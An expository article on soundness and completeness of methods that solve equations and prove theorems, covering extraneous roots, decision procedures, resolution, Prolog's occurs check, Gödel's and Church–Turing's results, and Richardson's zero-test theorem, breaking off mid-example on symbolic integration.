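# Soundness and completeness in AI systems that solve equations and prove theorems

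## What do soundness and completeness mean?

Logicians and computer scientists call a procedure sound if every answer it returns is correct, and complete if it eventually returns every correct answer. The terms come from formal logic, where they describe systems of inference rules, but they also apply to methods for solving equations, programs that search for proofs, and programs that only check proofs from elsewhere.

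Several kinds of software do this work. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or SymPy, transforms formulas by programmed rules. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether some choice of values makes a given logical formula about numbers or data structures true. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, lets people write statements and proofs as code, which a small program then checks. A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. It can write out a solution or a proof, but its design does not guarantee that the result is correct.

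### Solving equations

Let $S$ be the set of true solutions of an equation and $R$ the set of solutions that a method returns. The method is sound on that equation if every solution it returns is true ($R \subseteq S$), and complete if it returns every true solution ($S \subseteq R$). If it is both, $R = S$.

$S$ depends on which numbers are allowed as solutions. For $x^3 = 1$, the answer $\{1\}$ is complete over the real numbers but not over the complex numbers, where the equation has two more roots. $S$ can also be infinite, as it is for $\sin x = 0$. A complete method can then return a formula ($x = n\pi$ for every integer $n$) or list the roots one by one, as long as each root appears after finitely many steps. The definition includes the word "eventually" to allow such lists.

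Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own. A method that returns nothing is sound on every equation, and one that returns every real number is complete on every equation over the reals.

Now take

$$\sqrt{2x+3} = x.$$

Squaring both sides of $\sqrt{2x+3} = x$ gives $2x + 3 = x^2$, or $(x-3)(x+1) = 0$, so the candidates are $3$ and $-1$. In the original equation, $3$ works, since $\sqrt{9} = 3$, but $-1$ does not, since the left side is $\sqrt{1} = 1$ and the right side is $-1$. So $R = \{3, -1\}$ and $S = \{3\}$, and the method was complete but unsound. A number and its negative have the same square, so the squared equation includes the solutions of both $\sqrt{2x+3} = x$ and $\sqrt{2x+3} = -x$, and $-1$ solves the second.

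Textbooks call such a value an extraneous solution. Weisstein's *Extraneous Solution* traces these values to operations that are not reversible everywhere: squaring, multiplying by an expression that can equal zero, or applying any function that sends two different inputs to the same output. It also distinguishes them from values outside the equation's domain. In the example, $x = -1$ is in the domain because the expression under the root is $1$ there, so a solver that checked only for square roots of negative numbers would wrongly accept it.

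The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Starting from $x^2 = 3x$, divide both sides by $x$ and get $x = 3$. That is a true solution, but $0$ is one too, and it has gone. Division by $x$ makes sense only where $x \neq 0$, and the value it left out happened to be a root. Here $R = \{3\}$ and $S = \{0, 3\}$: sound, but incomplete. (Factoring the equation as $x(x-3) = 0$ keeps both roots.)

The general rule depends on the direction in which a step preserves truth. Suppose a step turns an equation $E$ with solution set $S$ into an equation $E'$ with solution set $S'$.

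- If every value that satisfies $E$ also satisfies $E'$, then $S \subseteq S'$. The step can only enlarge the set, so it loses nothing but may admit falsehoods. Squaring is of this kind, because $a = b$ implies $a^2 = b^2$.
- If every value that satisfies $E'$ also satisfies $E$, then $S' \subseteq S$. The step can only shrink the set, so it admits nothing false but may lose roots. Dividing by $x$ is of this kind, because $x = 3$ implies $x^2 = 3x$.

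A step that preserves truth in both directions, such as adding 5 to both sides, leaves the solution set unchanged. The inclusions chain together, so a calculation made up only of enlarging steps is complete, and one made up only of shrinking steps is sound. A calculation that mixes the two has neither guarantee. For example, the equation $x\sqrt{2x+3} = x^2$ has the solutions $0$ and $3$. Dividing by $x$ loses the root $0$, and then squaring adds the false root $-1$, so the calculation gives $3$ and $-1$.

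Substitution can make the answer sound, but it can't recover missing roots. Substituting each returned value into the original equation and keeping only those that satisfy it leaves $R \cap S$, which lies inside $S$ whatever $R$ was. If $R$ contained every root, then $R \cap S = S$ and the answer is exactly right. In the mixed example, substitution removes $-1$ and leaves $\{3\}$, which is sound but still missing the root $0$.

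Checking the returned roots could not have revealed that. The list $\{3\}$ is the whole answer to $x - 3 = 0$ but only half the answer to $x^2 = 3x$, and $3$ passes the substitution test in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires a fact about the equation. For example, a polynomial equation of degree $n$ has at most $n$ roots, so a solver that has found both $0$ and $3$ for $x^2 = 3x$ can stop. But a solver that has found only $3$ cannot infer from the degree that another root exists, since $(x-3)^2 = 0$ also has degree 2, and $3$ is its only root.

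This asymmetry arises because soundness concerns only the numbers on a finite list, which can each be checked by substitution, while completeness concerns every number not on it. In a method that ends with a check, a step that may add false roots is therefore safer than one that may lose true ones. Squaring requires an extra substitution at the end to remove any false roots, but dividing by $x$ can lose a root without the check detecting it.

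### From equations to logic

In logic, "derivable by the rules" replaces "returned by the solver", and "true in every model in which the premises are true" replaces "true solution". A model, or interpretation, fixes what the symbols mean and what objects they are about. A formula's truth can depend on these choices. In an example from *Decision Procedures* (Kroening and Strichman, 2016), the formula $\exists x.\ x + 0 = 1$ ("there is an $x$ such that $x + 0 = 1$") is true of the natural numbers if $+$ stands for addition, and false if it stands for multiplication. A conclusion follows from its premises when no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

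Logicians write $\Gamma \vdash \alpha$ when the rules derive the sentence $\alpha$ from the set of premises $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma \vDash \alpha$ when $\alpha$ is true in every model of $\Gamma$. The first is a fact about symbols on a page, the second a fact about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines the two properties as the two directions of a match between them:

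- soundness: if $\Gamma \vdash \alpha$, then $\Gamma \vDash \alpha$;
- completeness: if $\Gamma \vDash \alpha$, then $\Gamma \vdash \alpha$.

If $R$ is the set of derivable conclusions and $S$ is the set of conclusions that follow from the premises, then soundness again means $R \subseteq S$ and completeness again means $S \subseteq R$.

An example from Kroening and Strichman shows how checking truth values and applying proof rules can lead to the same conclusion. Let $A$ stand for "$x$ is a prime number greater than 2" and $B$ for "$x$ is odd". The claims $A \Rightarrow B$, $\neg\neg A$ (it is not the case that $A$ is false) and $\neg B$ cannot all be true. One way to show this is to check all four combinations of truth values for $A$ and $B$ and find that at least one claim is false in each. The other is to derive a contradiction. A rule that cancels double negations turns $\neg\neg A$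 into $A$. Modus ponens, the rule that derives $B$ from "if $A$ then $B$" and $A$, then gives $B$, which contradicts $\neg B$.

Small changes to these rules reproduce both algebraic failures. Without the double-negation rule, no rule applies to the three claims. Modus ponens needs $A$ on a line of its own, the contradiction rule needs a formula and its negation, and the claims include neither. They are still inconsistent, but the system can no longer prove it, so the system is sound but incomplete. Adding a rule that infers $A$ from $A \Rightarrow B$ and $B$ makes the system unsound. From the true statements "if 9 is a prime number greater than 2, then 9 is odd" and "9 is odd", the new rule infers that 9 is a prime number greater than 2, which is false.

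"Sound" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Philosophers call an argument sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. For example, if every prime number is odd and 2 is a prime number, it follows that 2 is odd, but this argument is not sound in the philosophers' sense because the first premise is false. A system of rules can derive that conclusion from those premises and still be sound, because a system's soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true.

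("Complete" has a double too. Logicians call a theory complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about that property.)

Writers on automated proof generally put soundness first. Sutcliffe's *Overview of Automated Theorem Proving* treats soundness as necessary for a prover to be useful, and completeness as only desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) explains that an incomplete program misses some truths, while an unsound one can draw false conclusions from true information. This priority applies to the results that reach the user, but not to every intermediate step, because a reliable test at the end can remove falsehoods introduced earlier, as the squaring example showed.

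### Rules, search and program

A set of inference rules determines which derivations are allowed but not which one to try next, so a program that searches for proofs has to choose. The rules, the search strategy that applies them, and the code that implements them can therefore differ in whether they are sound or complete.

A poor search strategy can leave many theorems unproved, but it cannot make sound rules unsound, because each line follows from earlier lines by a truth-preserving rule, whatever order the program produces them in. Temple University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* says that in resolution, a single rule on which many provers rely, the strategy for choosing which statements to combine may affect completeness but never soundness. Suppose that the rules allow a program to add or remove a double negation, and that it always works on its newest line. From $A$ it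 may validly derive $\neg\neg A$, then $\neg\neg\neg\neg A$, and so on forever, without reaching a theorem that is only a few steps away.

Real provers lose completeness in subtler ways. They save memory by subsumption, which means deleting a specific statement when they already have a more general one that implies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on automated reasoning, unrestricted subsumption destroys the completeness of resolution. Designers therefore have to limit where they apply it. The entry also notes that turning a set of rules into a working program always modifies the rules somewhat, so the program is strictly a new system. A completeness theorem about the original rules doesn't necessarily hold for the program.

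A programming mistake can also make a system unsound, because it can have the same effect as a bad rule. One remedy is to prove the program correct with a proof assistant. In *Bagahk*, Delaware (2007) did this kind of work in Coq, now called Rocq, and objected to the earlier habit of verifying only that such programs are sound. A program proved only to be sound could still fail to recognise a true formula.

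### Decision procedures and the answer "unknown"

Many questions about formulas and equations have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a formula is valid (true under every assignment of values) or whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. A decision procedure for one kind of question is an algorithm that halts with the correct answer on every input of that kind. A theory is, roughly, a fixed vocabulary together with a domain of values, such as linear inequalities over the integers. A theory is decidable if a decision procedure exists for all its formulas.

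Kuper (2019), in *Introduction to decision procedures, part 1*, and Kroening and Strichman give three conditions in nearly the same words: the procedure always terminates; when it returns "Valid", the formula is valid; and when the formula is valid, it returns "Valid". The second condition is soundness. The third implies that any other output means the formula is not valid.

A semi-decision procedure halts with yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, to find out whether $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ has a solution in positive whole numbers, a program can try $y = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and halt as soon as $61y^2 + 1$ is a perfect square. It halts at $y = 226{,}153{,}980$, with $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. The same search on $x^2 = 4y^2 + 1$ never halts. The two runs look alike for the first 226 million steps, and however long the second runs, it never shows that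 there is no solution. A separate argument shows this by rewriting the equation as $(x - 2y)(x + 2y) = 1$, which is impossible because both factors are whole numbers and $x + 2y$ is at least 3.

Such a search is complete under some definitions but not others. Kroening and Strichman require a complete procedure to terminate, so the search is incomplete by their definition. The definition more common in logic requires only that the procedure eventually answer yes whenever yes is correct, and the search meets that requirement. For some problems, provably no program can do better than a semi-decision procedure.

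Nobody can wait forever, so practical programs sometimes stop without an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three endings for a run of a prover: it finds a proof, it detects that no proof exists, or it runs out of resources. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for SMT solvers, similarly provides three labels for the status of a test problem: "sat" (some assignment of values makes the formulas true), "unsat" (none does) and "unknown". A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so one proves a formula with an SMT solver by checking its negation.

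The asymmetry from the algebra also applies to those labels. A solver can support "sat" by giving values that anyone can check by substitution. "Unsat" is a claim about every possible assignment, so no single assignment can support it. SMT-LIB therefore has a command that asks the solver for a proof after an "unsat" answer, although the option is off by default and each solver may use its own proof format.

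Answering "unknown" never breaks soundness, because it asserts nothing about the formula, so a solver that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. It does give up completeness, so it matters how often a solver does it. Kroening and Strichman remark that incomplete procedures do terminate in many practical cases, and that completeness can therefore be treated as a matter of degree. The natural measure is coverage, the share of solvable problems for which a procedure returns a correct answer. The corresponding measure for soundness is precision, the share of returned answers that are correct. A precision of 100 per cent on a thousand test problems applies only to those problems, whereas a soundness proof also covers untested inputs.

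### Proof checkers

A proof checker has a simpler job than any of these programs. It takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. It is sound if it rejects every invalid proof, and complete if it accepts every valid one.

A proof checker for a fully formal system can be both sound and complete, at least in principle. It goes through the proof line by line and confirms that each line is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. A proof has finitely many lines, so the checker always halts. It is therefore a decision procedure for whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, even where there is only a semi-decision procedure for whether the statement has a proof. One such semi-decision procedure generates every possible text in order of length, runs the checker on each, and halts at the first acceptance. This will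 find a proof if one exists, but for an interesting theorem it would take impractically long.

If a checker accepts a bad proof, a false statement may be accepted as a theorem and used in later proofs. Rejecting a good proof is less serious, because someone can rewrite it. A rejection also does not count against the statement, since a true theorem has any number of bad proofs. Completeness here covers only proofs written in the checker's own language. A correct argument in ordinary English that leaves routine steps to the reader does not count until somebody translates it and fills in the gaps.

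## Which procedures are provably sound and complete, and where is that impossible?

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be both sound and complete. Mathematicians have proved that some procedures that search for answers are also sound and complete. For other kinds of problem, they have proved that no procedure can be sound, complete and certain to halt.

### Linear equations

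Gaussian elimination solves systems of linear equations with three operations: swap two equations, multiply an equation by a nonzero number, or add a multiple of one equation to another. Take

$$x + 2y = 5, \qquad 3x + 4y = 11.$$

Subtracting three times the first equation from the second gives $-2y = -4$. Dividing by $-2$ gives $y = 2$, and subtracting twice that from $x + 2y = 5$ gives $x = 1$.

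Each of these steps can be undone by a step of the same kind. Adding three times the first equation to $-2y = -4$ brings back $3x + 4y = 11$, and multiplying $y = 2$ by $-2$ brings back $-2y = -4$. The steps therefore neither add nor remove solutions. The final system, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, has one solution, so the original has that solution and no other. Substituting these values into the original equations would not have ruled out other solutions.

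The same argument covers the other two outcomes. If the second equation is $2x + 4y = 11$, subtracting twice the first leaves $0 = 1$. No pair satisfies that, so the system has no solution, and the subtraction is a short certificate of this. If the second equation is $2x + 4y = 10$, the subtraction leaves $0 = 0$, and the solutions are all pairs $(5 - 2t,\, t)$. The method always halts because each round removes a variable from the remaining equations. For $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, the number of arithmetic operations grows roughly as $n^3$. The method is therefore a fast decision procedure for whether a linear system has a solution.

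The proof assumes only that the program can determine whether a coefficient is zero before dividing by it. This test is trivial for fractions, but it is the only hard part for more complicated expressions.

### Polynomials over the real numbers

Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for a much larger class of statements, those about real numbers that combine polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". One example is "Every cubic polynomial has a real root". Most theorems of school geometry also belong to this class once points are written as coordinates. Tarski's *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (reprinted in 1998) sets out the procedure. According to the University of California Press's page on the book, Tarski began the research in 1930 and a Paris publisher was to publish it in 1939, but the war intervened. The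 RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948, partly with a decision-making machine in mind.

The procedure works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement containing "there exists" or "for all" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For instance, if $a \neq 0$,

$$\exists x\; (ax^2 + bx + c = 0) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad b^2 - 4ac \geq 0.$$

The left side concerns infinitely many candidates for $x$, while the right side concerns only three given numbers. Inequalities are unavoidable here even if the original statement has none. *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* (2015) gives the example $\exists y\,(x = y^2)$, which holds exactly when $x > 0$ or $x = 0$. Once a program has eliminated every variable, it is left with only comparisons between numbers, such as $0 < 3$, which it can evaluate.

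*Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014) explains that Tarski's elimination method uses Sturm's theorem, a rule for counting the real roots of a polynomial without finding them. Programs now mostly use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975. It divides the space of possible values into finitely many regions, called cells, so that no polynomial in the problem changes sign within a cell. Testing one point in each cell therefore settles the question for every other point in that cell.

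Suppose the statement is that $x^2 + bx + 1 = 0$ has a real solution for every real $b$. As $b$ varies, the number of real roots can change only where two roots merge, which happens where the discriminant $b^2 - 4$ is zero. The boundary points $-2$ and $2$ divide the line of $b$-values into five cells.

| Cell | Value tested | Real roots of $x^2 + bx + 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b < -2$ | $-3$ | 2 |
| $b = -2$ | $-2$ | 1 |
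| $-2 < b < 2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| $b = 2$ | $2$ | 1 |
| $b > 2$ | $3$ | 2 |

A solution exists exactly when $b \leq -2$ or $b \geq 2$, so the statement about every $b$ is false. Five tests were enough for infinitely many values of $b$ because a proof guarantees that every number in a cell behaves like the tested one. Without such a proof, testing examples cannot in general establish a claim about all numbers.

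The method's drawback is its running time. To remove a variable, it computes a new set of polynomials (here just $b^2 - 4$) that mark the boundaries in the remaining variables. Both the number of polynomials and their degree can roughly square each time, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A quantity that grows as $2^{2^n}$ is 16 for $n = 2$, 65,536 for $n = 4$ and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n = 6$. The method was still an enormous improvement on Tarski's original one. *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* notes that no tower of exponentials of any fixed height bounds the running time of Tarski's method. The survey adds that later work showed doubly exponential growth to be inherent in quantifier elimination, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

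Deciding whether a formula is true takes somewhat less computation than finding an equivalent formula. *Polynomial Interrupt Timed Automata* (2015) mentions a later decision procedure that needs only exponential memory, along with a lower bound that already applies to formulas without multiplication. Even so, *Tarski's influence on computer science* concludes that real algebra is infeasible on inputs that are large but not exceptionally so, which means a procedure that is proven to halt can still take too long to be useful.

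### Resolution

Both methods so far depend on special facts about numbers. First-order logic can't rely on such facts because it applies "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" to objects of any kind. With suitable axioms, it can express nearly all of mathematics. Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), showed that a single inference rule, resolution, is enough for a sound and complete proof procedure for first-order logic.

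The rule works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative, called a literal, is a basic statement or the negation of one. If one clause contains $L$ and another contains $\neg L$, resolution infers a new clause made of everything else in the two:

$$\text{from } A \lor L \ \text{ and } \ B \lor \neg L, \ \text{ infer } \ A \lor B.$$

Resolving $P \lor Q$ with $\neg P \lor Q$ removes $P$ and leaves $Q$, since a repeated literal counts once. Resolving $Q$ with a third clause, $\neg Q$, leaves the empty clause, which has no literals. A clause is true only when at least one of its literals is true, so the empty clause is always false, and the three original clauses cannot all be true. To prove $Q$ from $P \lor Q$ and $\neg P \lor Q$, one therefore adds the negation of the conclusion, $\neg Q$, and derives the empty clause. Logicians call such a derivation a refutation.

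A single step is sound because $L$ is either true or false. If $L$ is true, then $\neg L$ is false, so something in $B$ must be true for the clause $B \lor \neg L$ to hold. If $L$ is false, something in $A$ must be true for $A \lor L$ to hold. In both cases $A \lor B$ holds. Besides soundness, Robinson required only that a program can always check whether an alleged use of an inference rule is valid. Earlier systems of logic also kept each step small enough for a person to see at a glance that it was correct, but Robinson saw no reason to keep that restriction for a machine.

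Resolution is refutation-complete, meaning that it can derive the empty clause from any set of clauses that cannot all be true. It can therefore prove any proposed consequence by refuting its negation. It is not complete in the ordinary sense, because it cannot derive every consequence directly. For example, $P \lor Q$ follows from $P$, but resolution cannot derive it from $P$ because the rule needs two clauses with a literal to cancel. Resolution can still prove $P \lor Q$ by refutation. The negation of $P \lor Q$ gives the clauses $\neg P$ and $\neg Q$, and resolving $\neg P$ with $P$ produces the empty clause.

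Robinson's proof of this starts with clauses that have no variables. Apply the rule until it gives nothing new, and suppose that the empty clause has not appeared. Then there is a way to make all the clauses true, and one can construct it letter by letter. Take the letters in any order and make each one true, unless that would leave some clause with all its literals false, in which case make it false. With the clauses $\neg P \lor Q$ and $\neg Q$, resolution adds $\neg P$. Making $P$ true would falsify $\neg P$, so $P$ becomes false. Making $Q$ true would falsify $\neg Q$, so $Q$ becomes false too, and all three clauses are true. (Without the added clause, the construction would have made $P$ true and then found no value for $Q$ that works.)

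The construction could fail only at a letter $L$ where both values falsify a clause. One of these clauses would consist of $L$ and literals that are already false, and the other of $\neg L$ and literals that are already false. Resolving them gives a clause whose literals are all already false. The set contains this clause, because it contains everything the rule can produce, and the clause isn't empty, by assumption. So a clause in the set was false before the construction reached $L$, which is a contradiction because the earlier choices left no clause false. The construction therefore succeeds whenever the empty clause is absent, so if the clauses cannot all be true, the set must contain the empty clause.

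With $n$ letters there are at most $4^n$ different clauses, so without variables the process always ends, and resolution is a decision procedure. With variables, the process may never end, and resolution also has to find substitutions. Write $s(x)$ for $x + 1$, and suppose the clauses are $\text{Even}(0)$, $\neg\text{Even}(x) \lor \text{Even}(s(s(x)))$ and $\neg\text{Even}(s(s(0)))$. The last two contain opposite literals only once $x$ is set to $0$. The unification algorithm finds the most general such substitution. Resolving the two clauses then gives $\neg\text{Even}(0)$, which resolves with $\text{Even}(0)$ to give the empty clause.

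By Herbrand's theorem, any set of clauses that cannot all be true has a finite set of variable-free instances that cannot all be true. Before unification, programs relied on this theorem, generating instances in bulk and testing them. Robinson gives an example with two clauses in which the right instances appear only after the program has built more than $10^{60}$ terms. Resolution refutes the same two clauses in one step. Robinson recalls that in an earlier program, the mathematician at the machine supplied promising instances by hand. His proof shows that unification makes this help unnecessary, since every resolution step between instances has a counterpart between the general clauses.

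The guarantee of halting does not carry over. Robinson's example has two clauses, which amount to "0 is a natural number" and "if $x$ is a natural number, so is $x + 1$". Resolution derives that 1 is a natural number, then 2, then 3, and never stops, although the clauses are consistent. Robinson's purity principle handles this case by letting a program discard a clause containing a literal that can never cancel against another clause. Other tests handle other cases, but he points out that no correct refutation procedure can halt on every input. This follows from a theorem of Alonzo Church, discussed below.

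### How a search can spoil good rules

Refutation completeness guarantees that a refutation exists, but a program still has to find it. The safe way is to use a fair search, which makes each possible inference after finitely many steps. One fair search makes all inferences from the original clauses, then all inferences from the enlarged set, and so on. A fair search can make inferences in many different orders, and even a neural network could choose which clauses to use first, as long as no inference is postponed forever.

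Fair search can be wasteful. In a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the level-by-level method needs 21 lines and derives the same clause six times. Linear resolution, which always combines the newest clause with an earlier one, gets there in eight lines, and it is still refutation complete. (The search must be able to go back and try other choices, of course.) Two stricter methods do lose completeness. Unit resolution requires one of the two clauses to be a single literal, and input resolution requires one of them to come from the original set. Neither can refute

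$$P \lor Q, \quad P \lor \neg Q, \quad \neg P \lor Q, \quad \neg P \lor \neg Q.$$

Unit resolution cannot start because none of the original clauses is a single literal. Input resolution can start, but it cannot finish because the last step must combine two opposite single literals, one of which would have to be an original clause. Designers still use both methods because they are fast.

Prolog is the best-known case of a search method that loses the guarantees provided by the inference rules it uses. A Prolog program is a list of clauses, and Prolog answers a query by looking for a refutation of its negation. In *A Prolog Technology Theorem Prover*, Stickel (1989) had to repair Prolog in three places to turn it into a real theorem prover.

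One fault is the order of search. Prolog tries clauses from top to bottom and follows each attempt as deep as it goes before trying another. Here is a two-line program, in which ":-" means "if":

```
linked(X, Y) :- linked(Y, X).
linked(a, b).
```

To find out whether `linked(a, b)` holds, Prolog applies the top clause and looks for `linked(b, a)`. It then applies the same clause again, returns to `linked(a, b)`, and repeats this forever without reaching the answer on the next line. Swapping the two lines fixes this program, but reordering does not fix every program. Bol, Apt and Klop (1991) note that detecting such endless branches is undecidable, since Prolog can express any computation. Stickel's remedy is to search with a depth limit of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, starting again each time. This search is fair, and it repeats less work than one might expect. If every step offers $b$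 choices, the repetition multiplies the total work by only about $b/(b-1)$, which is 2 for two choices and 1.11 for ten.

Prolog also cannot prove $Q$ from the clauses in the worked example above, $P \lor Q$ and $\neg P \lor Q$, even when the program contains every "if" form of both. It tries to prove $Q$ by proving $P$, and $P$ by proving $\neg Q$, but no clause yields $\neg Q$, so the search fails. Resolution would finish the proof here by using the negated goal. Stickel adds a rule with the same effect, which compares each new goal with the goals it came from. In this example, the reasoning is that if $Q$ is false then $P$ is true, and if $P$ is true then $Q$ is true, so $Q$ cannot be false.

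These two faults make Prolog incomplete, and its remaining fault, omitting the occurs check, makes it unsound. The check stops Robinson's unification algorithm from matching a variable with a longer expression that contains the same variable. Weijland (1990) reports in *Semantics for Logic Programs without Occur Check* that almost all implementations of Prolog omit it because it is slow. Stickel shows that Prolog can then "prove" from the clause "$X < X + 1$" that some number is less than itself. To match $Y < Y$ with $X < X + 1$, it sets $X$ equal to $Y$ and then $Y$ equal to $Y + 1$. No number satisfies the second equation, and the occurs check would have rejected the match.

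Programmers rarely notice that standard Prolog omits the occur-check. Drabent (2022), in *A note on occur-check*, remarks that the omission usually does no harm and proves conditions under which a program can safely run without the check. Stickel relies on a similar, older observation that the check is unnecessary if no variable appears twice in the head of a clause. His prover rewrites the other clauses so that it makes the check only where a variable repeats. This restores soundness with little overhead, whereas standard Prolog leaves soundness to the programmer.

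### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

In 1930, a year before his famous incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel published a completeness theorem for first-order logic. He showed that if a sentence is true in every model of a set of axioms, then the standard rules of the logic give a finite proof of it from those axioms. In the notation used earlier, $\Gamma \vDash \alpha$ implies $\Gamma \vdash \alpha$.

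Let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic with addition and multiplication, and whose axioms a program can list. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931), there is a sentence of arithmetic that $T$ neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's own version needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. By Gödel's second theorem, one such sentence expresses that $T$ is consistent.

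The two theorems are compatible because they use different standards for which sentences should be provable. Axioms for arithmetic describe the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also have other models, which contain additional elements larger than all of these. A sentence that $T$ leaves open is true in some models of $T$ and false in others, so it does not follow from the axioms, and the completeness theorem does not imply that it has a proof. Proof from $T$ is therefore complete if the correct answers are the sentences true in every model of $T$, but not if they are the sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. Adding axioms does not remove this incompleteness, because the incompleteness theorem applies to the enlarged theory as well. Similarly, $\{1\}$ was a complete set of solutions to $x^3 = 1$ over one set of numbers but not over another.

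No cleverer set of axioms can escape this limit, and the easiest explanation uses Alan Turing's 1936 work on what programs can do. Suppose a program $H$ could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. One could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ halts. When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what $H$ outputs about it. $H$ is wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

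Sentences of arithmetic can describe computations, because numbers can encode the successive states of a program. Suppose that everything $T$ proves about such computations is true, and that $T$ proves of every program either that it halts or that it never halts. Then we could decide whether any given program halts by generating $T$'s proofs until we found a proof of either statement, but no procedure can decide this for every program. So if the first assumption holds, there is some program for which $T$ proves neither statement. That program never halts, because a run that halts is a finite calculation that $T$ could verify. "This program never halts" is therefore a true sentence that $T$ cannot prove.

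Also in 1936, Church and Turing independently showed that no decision procedure exists for validity in first-order logic. Turing described how to write, for each machine, a formula that is valid exactly when the machine eventually does a certain thing, so a program that decided validity would also decide whether the machine does it. Validity is still semi-decidable, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that the exhaustive proof search described earlier succeeds for every valid formula. Non-validity is not even semi-decidable, because if it were, one could decide validity by running the two searches side by side until one halted.

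Robinson's remark follows from this theorem. Some consistent sets of clauses make any correct resolution prover run forever, and no collection of tests like the purity principle can detect all of them.

### Whole numbers and the test for zero

The same barrier exists in ordinary algebra. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, in any number of unknowns, has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that there is none. He completed a line of work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, and the result is stronger than Hilbert's question required. For every set of natural numbers whose membership is semi-decidable, there is a polynomial equation

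$$p(a, x_1, \ldots, x_n) = 0$$

that has a solution in whole numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ exactly when $a$ belongs to the set. Number all programs, and let the set contain the numbers of those that halt. A method for solving Hilbert's problem would then solve the halting problem.

Whether a solution exists is still semi-decidable, by the same kind of search as for $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$, and many special cases are decidable. With one unknown, for example, a nonzero whole-number root must divide the constant term, so $x^3 - 7x + 6 = 0$ has only eight candidates, and substitution finds $1$, $2$ and $-3$. The general problem has no decision procedure. It follows, by the argument used for Gödel's theorem, that for any sufficiently strong and correct set of axioms, there is a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solutions but that the axioms cannot prove has none.

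Tarski's method settles these questions for the real numbers, even though there are far more of them than whole numbers. It works because a polynomial in one real variable changes sign only finitely often, so finitely many cells suffice. No formula built from polynomials over the reals can define the set of whole numbers, because they are infinitely many separate points on the line.

The sine function can. The expression $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, so the equation

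$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n)^2 + \sin^2(\pi x_1) + \cdots + \sin^2(\pi x_n) = 0$$

has a solution in real numbers exactly when $p = 0$ has one in whole numbers, since a sum of squares is zero only if every square is. Adding one familiar function to Tarski's language makes it undecidable.

Daniel Richardson published a sharper result of this kind in 1968, two years before Matiyasevich's, using an earlier theorem about equations with exponents. He considered expressions in a single variable $x$ built from the rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ with addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and the absolute value. No algorithm can determine, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all $x$. The absolute value turns a question about signs into one about zero, because $|u| + u$ is identically zero exactly when $u$ is never positive.

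Half of a zero test does exist. If an expression of this kind isn't identically zero, then it is nonzero at some fraction, and a program that evaluates it at more and more fractions, with more and more digits and strict bounds on the rounding error, will eventually find one. If the expression is identically zero, the program never stops, and no number of digits settles the matter. Calculation to ten decimal places gives zero for

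$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} - 262{,}537{,}412{,}640{,}768{,}744,$$

but the true value is about $-7.5 \times 10^{-13}$.

Gaussian elimination requires only a way to tell whether a coefficient is zero. Computer algebra systems also have to recognise zero to simplify expressions, cancel factors and confirm that two answers agree, so Richardson's theorem seriously limits them.

### Symbolic integration, on both sides of the line

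Integration in closed form illustrates what a decision procedure can do and what limits it. An elementary function can be written with the arithmetic operations, roots, exponentials and logarithms (trigonometric functions are included, since complex exponentials express them). The derivative of an elementary function is always elementary, but an antiderivative may not be. For example, $e^{x^2}$ has an antiderivative, but it is not elementary.

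How could anyone prove that, given the infinite variety of formulas? In the 1830s Joseph Liouville proved that if an elementary function $f$ has an elementary antiderivative at all, then it has one of the form

$$v_0 + c_1 \ln v_1 + \cdots + c_k \ln v_k,$$

where the $c_i$ are constants and each $v_i$ uses only the ingredients already present in $f$. New logarithms may appear, but nothing else new. For $f = e^{x^2}$ this narrows the possibilities to $r(x)\,e^{x^2}$, where $r$ is a ratio of polynomials. Its derivative is $(r' + 2xr)\,e^{x^2}$, so what remains is to solve

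$$r' + 2xr = 1.$$

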